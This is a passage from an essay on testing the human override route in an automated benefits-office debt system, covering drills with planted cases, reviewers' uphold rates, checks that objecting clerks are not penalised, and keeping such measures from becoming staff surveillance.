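A clerk may catch an error and press the right button, but her message may go to a reviewer who is on holiday. A drill measures how long the route takes after the clerk reports the error. For example, at 4:40 on a Friday afternoon, without telling the reviewer, the tester asks a clerk to hold a planted case. The tester then records whether the letter stops, when the reviewer decides, and when the correction reaches the claimant's file. Such a drill would quickly have exposed the fault in the hospital scheme whose warnings sometimes went to voicemail.

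The EDPS checklist recommends measuring operators' average reaction time. This could miss delays because it covers the clerk but not the person who has to answer her, and because an average can seem acceptable even if nobody answers on Fridays. The office should look at the slowest replies and hold drills when the route is most likely to fail, such as during staff holidays or just after 30 flags from one employer arrive together.

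Twenty successful drills in a row are some evidence that a route works, but a route that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. Reviewers may also learn to spot drills and answer them before the real cases. And a reviewer can meet any deadline by telling the clerk to send the letter without checking the case. The tester should therefore use both correct and mistaken flags, and check the reviewer's decision as well as the response time.

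### The share of objections that reviewers uphold

The office can also track what share of the clerks' escalations the reviewer upholds. A very low share may mean that clerks misunderstand the program, or that the reviewer dismisses their escalations regardless of merit. The head of audit can find out which by rechecking a sample of the rejected escalations.

If the reviewer upholds a very high share of objections, clerks may be afraid to object. In the earlier model, a clerk who faced a heavy sanction objected only when she was more than 77% sure that a letter was wrong. If her estimates were accurate, the reviewer would uphold more than 77% of her objections, and her manager might praise her judgement even though she was sending every letter she thought was only 60% likely to be wrong. An office that wants to hear from clerks who are much less sure has to accept that the reviewer will reject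 many of their objections.

For the same reason, a target for this share would do harm. Clerks could meet a high target by keeping their doubts to themselves, and the reviewer could meet a low one by relabelling objections as "queries".

Comparing clerks' reports with claimants' challenges can help test the route. The ICO's draft on safeguards advises organisations to monitor how often human reviewers change decisions after people challenge them, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. In the benefits office, they may also point to a fault in the route. If claimants win dozens of challenges a month against letters that no clerk questioned, either the clerks can't see the errors or they aren't reporting them. A small number of challenges doesn't show that the route works, because many people pay a debt they don't owe or never understand the letter.

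### What happens to people who object

A promise not to penalise good-faith mistakes is hard to check from the written policy. An agency can test it by comparing the later appraisals of clerks who objected with those of colleagues who didn't but had similar grades, workloads and earlier ratings. The comparison is probably most useful for clerks whose objections turned out to be wrong, since the promise is meant to protect them.

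Detecting whether clerks are penalised for objecting takes far more people than one office has. Suppose managers rate staff from 1 to 5, ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, and objecting lowers a clerk's rating by 0.3 points on average. An agency would need about 112 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An office with ten clerks would have to pool its figures with many others. On its own, it could at least ask the head of audit to speak privately with each clerk who made a mistaken objection, six months afterwards.

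Even a large comparison can mislead if careful clerks object more often and also get better ratings, because their good work could hide a penalty for objecting. If the agency allocated flags at random, some clerks would receive more wrong flags by chance and so have more reason to object. The agency could then check whether those clerks later got worse ratings. This method needs even more people, because chance makes only a modest difference to how many wrong flags each clerk receives.

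A manager who knows about the comparison can keep the ratings equal and punish people in other ways, such as giving them worse shifts or letting a temporary contract lapse. The agency should compare those outcomes too, and include people who have left. Otherwise, a manager who had driven out every critic would appear to treat critics well.

### Keeping the tests from becoming surveillance

All these measures record who objected, how fast and how often they were right. Managers could easily use these records against the people the route is supposed to protect. A clerk who has seen a colleague disciplined for missing a planted error may object to everything or look for another job.

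Scores for individual clerks would often be unfair anyway. A clerk who catches 60% of wrong flags in the long run has an 18% chance of missing at least three of her four planted cases in a quarter. If a manager ranked the ten clerks on four cases each, the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing every override and reporting measures such as override frequency to management. It doesn't specify whether managers may see the figures for each employee. The proposed Right to Override Act would mostly prohibit employers from sharing that information. An office could apply the same principle by having the head of audit keep the names and give managers only the totals. If the random rechecks suggest that a clerk is carelessly clearing valid debts, the head of audit can raise it with her first. A clerk who carelessly sends wrong letters should be treated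 the same way.

With ten clerks, even the totals can identify someone. If objections fall by half in the week one clerk is on leave, her manager can probably guess who usually makes them. Quarterly totals would make that harder, and the software can still count upheld objections each week to determine when to suspend the program.
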